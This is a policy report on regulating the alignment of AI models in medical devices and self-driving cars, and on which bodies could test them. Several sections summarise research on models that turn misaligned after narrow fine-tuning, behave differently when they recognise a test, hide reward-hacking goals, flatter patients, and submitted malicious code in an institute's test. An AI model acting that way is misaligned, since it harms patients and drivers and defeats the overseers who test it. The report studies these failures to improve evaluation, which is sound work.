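The FDA's benchmarking would probably have missed the problem. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and models sometimes scored above 80% where people using them scored below 20%. They also repeated the study with AI models playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores showed no relationship to real people's scores across scenarios. Digital Health Insights lists communication among the five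 areas that the FDA's exam would cover, but a maker that tested it with simulated patients could get a reassuring result that was badly wrong.

Clinical confirmation would work better if it involved ordinary patients. An actor who has studied a case may describe it more completely than someone who has just fallen ill, and in shadow deployment no patient sees the device's answer. The remaining option is a prospective study, which the FDA would not require for every device. Studies of how patients use the product, like those UpDoc's maker ran, could find some of the problems a prospective study would find, at much lower cost.

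The trial took place in 2024, and the more recent tests of ChatGPT Health used written prompts instead of people. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether the people using them will too. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models without users, giving each model the same 45 cases ten times, and found no overall improvement with newer models. The most accurate, o1-mini, reached 74% accuracy.

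NHTSA's behavioral competencies would miss the equivalent problem in cars that still rely on a driver. Testing whether the software can merge or yield does not measure whether a person understands its warning and takes over in time.

### Narrow training with wide effects

When a product maker fine-tunes a model for one task, the model's behavior on other tasks can change too. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming and sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.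 The rate was about 50% for the later GPT-4.1. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

The headline rate depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions the original researchers had fixed in advance. The effect also seems to depend on what the training examples imply about the assistant. Training on the same insecure code did not produce similar misalignment when the user in the examples explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class.

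Training on bad medical or automotive advice can cause the effect too. Betley and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues (2025) saw misalignment rates of up to 40% after fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless recommendations about extreme sports. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in one field at a time, including health and car maintenance. The wrong answers produced broad misalignment in every case, and subtle errors produced slightly more of it than absurd ones. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives an example in which the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank as its first idea when a user asked for ways to make money quickly.

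Device makers would not train a model on bad advice deliberately, but they might do so by accident. Wang and colleagues found that mixtures of right and wrong answers could also cause broad misalignment, depending on the share of wrong ones. The origin of the text seems to matter as well. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human-written web documents about villains and domination, and on synthetic questions and answers based on those documents. Only the synthetic data reliably made the models misaligned. A maker that has a large model write its training examples may therefore face more risk than one that uses real clinic letters, although the study did not include clinical text.

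Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the work on 12 open models. Training on insecure code consistently misaligned only two of them, both with more than 200 billion parameters, but training on reckless medical advice affected all 12. The medical result is less surprising because some of the test questions were about safety and harm. Stopping the training early avoided the problem in five of seven cases with insecure code, while the model kept at least 90% of what it had learned about the task. Early stopping never worked for the medical advice. Based on results from a smaller model, Betley and colleagues had doubted that it would be enough even for code.

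*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that training on insecure code tends to produce control-seeking and privacy violations, while training on incorrect advice leads to directly harmful recommendations. Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such wide effects. Scores can also change substantially when a different AI model grades the same answers.

The FDA's tests would easily catch a device that had learned to give reckless medical advice. A discharge assistant whose training data are mostly right would be harder to catch. It might answer questions about wound care correctly but encourage an angry patient to confront his ex-wife. Benchmarking would catch this only if the maker included questions outside the device's job. Betley and colleagues found that misalignment was stronger when a question resembled the training examples in format, so the maker should ask these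 off-topic questions through the finished assistant, with its usual prompt and documents. Even this could miss a fault that appears only when the user's message contains a particular word. Betley and colleagues deliberately created such a fault.

The problem may be easy to repair once someone finds it. OpenAI used 120 examples of secure code to reduce its insecure-code model's rate of misaligned answers to zero.

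It is unclear how much this matters for cars. These researchers measured what models wrote, not how they drove, and a model that only plans a path cannot give criminal advice. NHTSA's competencies would cover only the model's driving. Carmakers should still check the teacher model for misalignment before distilling a smaller one from it, because Schreiber and Goldstein cite work in which misalignment was passed on through distillation.

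### Recognizing a test

Every result so far applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way there as in the test. A model that can tell it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, might behave differently.

In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports the institute's later replays of the scenario, in which newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were in a test. The newer models may be safer, or they may behave better when they notice a test, and the attack rate alone can't distinguish these explanations. When researchers asked Mythos 5 separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful, so asking a model about good conduct is a poor way to find out what it will do.

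This test involved an autonomous software agent, so it does not show that a medical chatbot treats patients worse than it treats examiners. But medical benchmarks would be easy for a model to recognize. An exam case usually begins with the patient's age and sex and lists every relevant symptom in order, while a real patient may type "feel weird since tues, normal??" A device could pass the FDA's benchmarking partly because its model recognized the exam style.

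Shadow deployment is the best protection among the FDA's options, since the device receives real cases as they arrive. A maker could also rewrite its benchmark cases in the style of real messages and check whether the answers change. If they do, the benchmark score would be misleading, though the maker wouldn't know whether the model had detected the test or the rewritten messages were harder to interpret.

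Vehicle regulators have faced a simpler version of this problem. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognized an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. Volkswagen did this on purpose, but a learned driving model could come to behave differently on a test track than on public roads without anyone intending it, for example because its training included many runs on a track with foam pedestrians. Competency tests on a track would miss this difference. Unannounced tests on public roads, or comparing track results with fleet records, might reveal it.

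### Whether a driving model's explanation matches its path

Driving models that write out their reasoning seem to let evaluators check more than the car's movements. Waymo's paper *EMMA* reports that planning improved by 6.7% when the model described the important objects and its driving decision before giving the path. The written reasoning therefore probably influences the path, though the gain may come from training on such descriptions.

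In *Alpamayo-R1*, NVIDIA's engineers used reinforcement learning to make a driving model's written explanations match its planned paths. Software translated each path into simple actions, such as braking or steering left, and compared them with the actions in the explanation. The model got a reward when the two agreed, and they agreed more often after training. A separate AI model graded the quality of the reasoning, which improved by 45%.

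But agreement doesn't show that the stated reason is the real one. A car might slow because of a shadow on the road while the explanation mentions a pedestrian on the sidewalk, and that would still count as a match. To find out, engineers could remove the pedestrian from the images and see whether the car still slows. They could also change the explanation before the model produces the path and see whether the path changes too.

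Testing a car against NHTSA's behavioral competencies would not reveal a false explanation, because the examiner would measure only what the car does. That is reasonable for a driving test, since a car that stops for every school bus is safe around school buses even if it gives absurd reasons. The explanation matters when someone relies on it as evidence, for instance in a safety case or after a crash. If a car braked for a shadow but reported a pedestrian, engineers who believed the report would work on pedestrian detection, and the car would keep braking for shadows.

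### When narrow design is enough

Limiting the model's freedom, as UpDoc does with its fixed dose calculator, removes most of these problems in some products but not in others.

| Product | What the model controls | Is narrow design enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Software that flags fractures on a scan | A yes-or-no answer | Yes, because ordinary testing covers nearly everything it can do |
| Insulin app with a fixed dose calculator | The conversation and the readings it records | Mostly, if the maker tests what the app records |
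| Voice assistant for music and climate | A short list of commands | Mostly, if separate code enforces the list |
| Driving model with a rule-based check on its path | The planned path | Partly, because rules cover curbs better than judgment |
| Discharge assistant that answers any question | The advice | No |
| Therapy chatbot | The treatment itself | No |

For software that flags fractures, *u* in the earlier formula is close to zero. Users can't argue with it or flatter it, and it can't bring up crimes such as bank robbery. A regulator that tests it on a good sample of scans, including scans from new hospitals and machines, has little reason to study the model's character.

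The insulin app is safer than an open chatbot but not completely protected, because fixed software limits bad outputs better than bad inputs. If a patient said, "I'm a bit shaky, but it's nothing," and a sycophantic model recorded no symptoms, the calculator would treat the patient as symptom-free, and any rule that stops dosing when symptoms appear would not trigger. UpDoc's default limit of 20% on each dose change reduces the danger, though four 20% increases in a row would roughly double the dose if the clinician's maximum allowed it. There is no public evidence that UpDoc makes this mistake. Its maker or the FDA could check with a few hundred test conversations in which patients play down their symptoms, which would cost much less than a general study of the model's honesty.

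Fixed rules protect patients less in the discharge assistant. Code that displays an emergency number may miss an unusual description of chest pain, and even when the number appears, the model can still write underneath it that the pain is probably heartburn. Restricting the assistant to prepared answers would make it safer but remove most of the reason for using a general-purpose model. As long as patients can ask anything, sycophancy affects how the product performs in its intended use, so even someone who cares only about product safety should want the regulator to test for it.

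That removes much of the disagreement, but not all. A maker can test the finished product for sycophancy, poor questioning or bad off-topic advice, once it knows to look for them. Product tests cannot settle whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, or whether some rare word triggers a hidden fault. Knowing how the developer trained and examined the model would provide evidence on those questions that more test cases would not.

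Therapy chatbots need the most evidence of this kind because the conversation is the treatment. In November 2025, the FDA asked its outside advisers about a hypothetical prescription chatbot for depression, built on a large language model. According to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the advisers wanted independent investigators to run high-quality trials over a substantial time before such a product was used without a clinician. They also doubted that patients on a waiting list were an ideal comparison group, and several wanted the label to name the foundation model. A long trial would be a good test of whether the chatbot relieves depression on average. It could still miss a case in which, months later, a patient says he feels well enough to stop his medication and the chatbot agrees because he wants it to.

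## Who has the access and skill to test for alignment

Finding out whether a model recognizes tests or has a hidden fault may require access to its weights or training records, and specialists who know what to look for. No single body combines the legal power, access and staff to do this with knowledge of how patients or drivers use the product.

| Body | Legal power to demand access | Access in practice | Staff | Knowledge of the use |
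|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's device center | Over device makers, but not developers that only supply a model | The finished device and what its maker can provide | 2,260 in 2024, then a loss of about 22% | Strong in medicine |
| NHTSA's automation office | Broad, though NHTSA mostly uses it after a suspected defect | Crash reports and companies' answers | About seven before the 2025 cuts | Strong in vehicles |
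| US center for testing AI models | None | Early access to some models by agreement | Budget for about 40 specialists | Mainly security |
| UK AI Security Institute | None | Early access to leading models by agreement | Over three times the US center's | Mainly security |
| EU AI Office | Strong over general-purpose models | Enforcement began only in August 2026 | Over 125 in 2025, for all its tasks | Little |
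| European notified bodies | Over the device maker, with more from August 2028 | The device and its technical file | No public count of AI specialists | Strong in medical devices |
| Model developers | They need none | Complete | Probably the most specialists | Little about any one product |

### The FDA's device center

The FDA can refuse to clear a device if the evidence is insufficient, but it can't make an outside developer open its records, and the proposed master file would be voluntary. The agency has also lost staff. MedTech Dive calculated from government data that its total workforce fell by about 21% between September 2024 and January 2026. In February 2025 the Trump administration fired hundreds of FDA employees, including scores who worked on AI and digital health, according to Pink Sheet's *Weekend US FDA Layoffs Cost Device Center Many AI And Digital Health*. The agency called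 many of them back, but more cuts followed in April, and experienced people kept leaving.

The device center's 2025 annual report omitted its headcount, and a government spokesman would not provide one. ProPublica reported that the center had lost about 22% of its staff by August 2025. Submissions rose from 20,727 in 2024 to 21,780 in 2025, according to MedTech Dive. If ProPublica's figure is right, the center now handles about a third more submissions per employee than in 2024.

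The center said it was still on track for its review deadlines, but the damage from turnover is more visible in the consistency of its advice. One lawyer told MedTech Dive about a client who got the center's feedback on an analysis of AI performance, then learned a year later that the center's expectations had changed. Turnover would probably do more harm in alignment testing, where reviewers have no settled pass marks.

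Rehiring has been slow. In spring 2026 the government said that the FDA was hiring more than 1,000 reviewers, inspectors and investigators, but its main jobs site listed 13 FDA openings on March 25. By October the center was on a "recruiting tear", according to RAPS's *Tarver*. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the agency still had more than 1,000 vacancies a month later. Sean Boyd, a former head of one of the center's offices, estimates that a new reviewer needs two to three years of training, so someone hired this month would finish between late 2028 and late 2029.

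New reviewers will also have few examples to learn from, because the FDA says it has not yet authorized a generative device. The University of Maryland's *New UMD-FDA Collaboration to Advance Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* announced that the center has started a research project on the reliability of AI devices. A university can provide skilled people, but it has no more right than the FDA to inspect the internals of a commercial model.

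An audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, raises doubts about the FDA's idea of accepting less evidence before sale and monitoring more afterward. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) covers 3,934 recalls from fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Manufacturers identified the problem in 96% of them and the FDA in 4%, although FDA officials review two to four million reports of injuries and malfunctions a year. The officials also told GAO they lacked the staff to close recalls within their three-month goal, and this was before the 2025 cuts. If manufacturers find nearly all the faults, a device could stay on the market for a long time with a fault its manufacturer doesn't recognize as one, such as excessive agreement with patients.

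In its 2026 funding law, Congress ordered the FDA to report on any legal changes it needs to monitor AI devices after release, according to the Congressional Research Service. The FDA could use that report to request authority to question model developers.

### NHTSA's automation office

On paper, NHTSA can demand information from more parties than the FDA can. The Safety Act lets it order "any person" to answer questions under oath, so it could question NVIDIA directly about how a driving model was trained. An order to Alibaba would be much harder to enforce.

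Finding people to assess the answers is difficult. NHTSA set up its Office of Automation Safety in 2023. The Washington Post reported that the office had about seven employees in February 2025, when the administration fired three of them. Reuters reported later that year that NHTSA was losing more than a quarter of its roughly 770 employees, mostly through voluntary departures. The Transportation Department's inspector general had already found in 2023 that NHTSA's defect investigators were missing their own deadlines.

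NHTSA is trying to learn about AI. In November 2025 it presented research on AI and functional safety at an industry conference, and the program for its own research meeting that month included methods of training and validating AI. Its March 2026 report to Congress lists both but mentions no work with an AI testing body.

### The American and British testing bodies

The US government's main office for testing advanced models, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The office is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

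The center has about $15 million this year. IFP, a think tank in Washington, estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total, so the entire budget would pay for about 43 employees and leave nothing for computing. The White House has requested $27 million for 2027. IFP estimates that the center needs $84 million for the tasks the administration has already given it, which mainly concern national security and competition with China.

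The center's specialists have a good reputation. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work on language models at OpenAI. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no agency or developer has to act on the center's findings. The center tested one of Anthropic's models days before the Commerce Department forced the model's withdrawal in June, and seems to have had little influence on the decision.

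The center relies on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that in May 2026 the center reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. A bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish the center in law but keep such agreements voluntary. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. NIST has since posted news about a Chinese model released in August, so the halt was either partial or temporary. If it still covers American models, the FDA and device makers can't read the center's findings on the models they are most likely to use.

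The center also concentrates on different risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. A model can pass tests for those risks and still give a patient with chest pain the answer he wants to hear. The center does examine foreign models for backdoors and other covert behavior, which could be useful for cars because NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 began as Alibaba's Qwen.

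The UK AI Security Institute has close to $90 million in funding, almost six times the center's, and more than three times its staff. Like the center, it has no power to demand access, but developers cooperate with it. Transformer found that the published safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable credit the institute with finding several vulnerabilities but don't credit the American center with finding any. The institute also studies how models behave when nobody has told them to misbehave, as in its July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5. It has no formal role in reviewing American devices or cars.

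### Europe's legal powers

The AI Office has the strongest legal position of the testing bodies. Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, request access through the developer's interface or to the source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) adds that the July amendment allows the office to inspect companies on site and accept binding commitments from them. The Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff, but many of them work on research funding and industrial policy. The office has limited powers over a finished medical device or car.

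Roughly fifty notified bodies assess medical devices in Europe, and they know those devices well. When the AI Act's high-risk duties take effect in August 2028, these bodies will have the right to see a device maker's training and test data. If everything else isn't enough, they will also be able to request the trained model, including its parameters. But that request goes to the device maker, and the small company behind the discharge assistant can't hand over the weights of a model that runs on someone else's servers. The right to request a model will therefore help most when device makers run the model themselves.

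### Cooperation between the two kinds of body

CAISI appears to have no public agreement, joint evaluation or staff exchange with either the FDA or NHTSA. NIST's partial list of the center's partners includes the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. The center's announcements don't mention either regulator. The nearest precedent is a task force on national security testing that the center's predecessor formed in November 2024, which included the National Institutes of Health, a sister agency of the FDA.

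Cooperation would not require a new law. The center already has a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to help evaluate AI systems before purchase. IFP notes that other agencies can also pay the center for evaluations or lend it staff. An FDA reviewer who spent six months there would learn how to test a model and teach the center's staff what patients ask.

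Confidentiality is a harder problem, because developers guard their weights and the FDA would not want a developer to see its test questions in advance. NIST's *Announcement* describes joint research with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for secure computation between organizations. If the research succeeds, an agency might be able to test a hosted model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions.

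### What present methods can deliver

Most alignment assessment consists of behavioral tests. Testers put the model in many situations, often with a second AI model playing the user and a third grading the replies, and count how often it flatters, deceives or exceeds its instructions. Anyone who can use the model can run these tests, including a device maker or an FDA reviewer. The tests produce error rates for the situations tested and are good for comparing two versions of a model. But they can miss faults that appear only in unusual situations, and their results can mislead if the model recognizes that it is being tested. They also take more skilled labor than one might expect. IFP notes that evaluators sometimes have to read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to find out how it reached an answer.

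Developers publish their own test results in system cards, long reports that accompany major models. These reports are often the best evidence a device maker can get, since the developer can test unreleased versions and examine the model's internal workings. But the developer chooses the tests and decides what to publish, and it tests the model without the hospital's documents or the device maker's prompt.

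Interpretability research examines the activity inside a model as it works. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that when researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to recognizing a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some scenarios. A behavioral test alone could not have shown this. Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team has made progress in translating a model's internal activity into text and that the company uses such tools in its monitoring, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

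An experiment at Anthropic suggests how much access matters. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with the concealed goal of exploiting known errors in the scoring system used in its training. Four teams then tried to discover the goal. The three that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. A single failure is weak evidence, and the researchers had planted the goal, so there was something to find. But the FDA and most device makers have only the fourth team's level of access to a hosted model.

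These methods can find particular faults, estimate how common they are under stated conditions, and give some evidence about their causes, but none of them can certify that a model is aligned.

### From the base model to the product

Even a thorough assessment of the base model may no longer hold after a device maker fine-tunes it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to undo much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's training to refuse dangerous requests. Harmless training data also weakened its refusals, though less. This problem differs from emergent misalignment because it can occur even when the training data contains nothing wrong.

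Fine-tuning can also improve a model, as when medical training made MedGemma more resistant to insistent patients. Testing only the base model can therefore underestimate the fine-tuned model as well as overestimate it.

A driving model that a carmaker distills from Alpamayo is several development steps removed from Qwen, the general-purpose model that a central body would test. The carmaker's model has its own weights and outputs a path instead of conversation, so the central body would learn very little about how that model drives by testing how honestly Qwen answers questions.

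The best remedy is to run the same tests on the base model and the finished product and compare the answers. If sycophancy is about as common in both, the rest of the base model's assessment is more likely to apply to the product. If sycophancy is twice as common in the product, someone needs to examine the product's model again.

How much specialist time a central assessment would save depends largely on how often that happens. Suppose twenty devices use the same model, a full assessment of the model takes a specialist six months, and checking each device takes one month.

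| Arrangement | Calculation | Specialist-months |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the model again for every device | 20 × (6 + 1) | 140 |
| Assess the model once, then check each device | 6 + 20 × 1 | 26 |
| Assess it once, but repeat half of the work for every device because of fine-tuning | 6 + 20 × (1 + 3) | 86 |

At IFP's cost per employee, these come to roughly $4.1 million, $760,000 and $2.5 million. The time estimates are invented, but with other estimates a central assessment would still save the most when product makers change the model least.

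### Leaving everything to the sector regulator

The case for letting the FDA or NHTSA do all the testing is that one agency would examine the model and the product together. A reviewer who knows that patients often play down chest pain will test for a different kind of dishonesty than a security specialist would. The FDA can also refuse to clear the device, so a maker has to take its findings seriously. This arrangement suits heavily fine-tuned products, because most of the assessment has to be repeated for them anyway.

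The main objection is that the agencies lack capacity. The FDA would have to hire scarce specialists on government pay while it is still replacing ordinary reviewers, and NHTSA would start with an office smaller than a single Waymo development team. The two agencies would also repeat much of each other's work on models with a common origin. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce separately argues that the FDA should develop its evaluation standards with industry and standards bodies instead of alone. That would spread the work of writing tests, but the FDA would still need staff who could judge their quality.

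### Testing the model once, centrally

Under the second arrangement, CAISSI or a similar body would assess each important model once, and the FDA and NHTSA would test the products. The few available specialists would work in one place and could use the access that developers have already agreed to. They could also recognize when the same fault appears in a medical device and a car, a connection neither agency would see alone.

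A central assessment's result may not carry over to the model as it is used in a particular device or vehicle, and a sector regulator could treat a good result as settling the matter. The assessment would need to list the prompts, settings and kinds of fine-tuning it covers. The central body might also test the wrong models. CAISI and the UK institute concentrate on the most capable models, while a careful device maker may prefer an older or smaller one that it can run itself and keep unchanged.

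CAISI would also need a new mandate to test for sycophancy and for behavior that changes under observation, along with secure funding and a legal right of access. The White House replaced the center's director in April 2026 after four days in the job, which casts doubt on whether a regulator could depend on the center for the 12-year life of a car.

### Independent assessors under supervision

Private assessors could examine both the model and the product. They can pay market salaries and grow with demand, and a government agency would only have to supervise them. Europe's notified bodies already work this way for devices. The FDA has a narrower program in which accredited laboratories test devices against recognized standards. RAPS reported that its device center has turned this from a pilot into a full program.

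A similar system for models is under discussion in Congress. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from Representative Obernolte's office, would include audits by "independent verification organizations". According to Transformer, CAISI would license and oversee the auditors. Leading developers would have to use one but would not have to follow its recommendations. The draft covers developers of the most advanced models, so the FDA or NHTSA would still have to arrange for someone to assess the medical devices or vehicles.

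The main objection is that companies choose and pay their assessors, who may lose business if they are strict. This arrangement failed in Europe when the notified body TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years. The assessors relied heavily on the company's records and announced their visits in advance. A model developer has far more opportunity to make its product look good to an assessor, since it controls the servers and can choose which version to present.

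A supervising agency could reduce these risks by assigning the assessors itself, paying them from a common fund and repeating a sample of their tests. It would need some specialists, though many fewer than if it did all the testing itself, and a standard to hold assessors to. The FDA's accredited laboratories can work independently because there is an agreed way to test electrical insulation. No comparable standard exists for honesty in a language model, so two competent assessors could examine the same discharge assistant and disagree about whether it passes.
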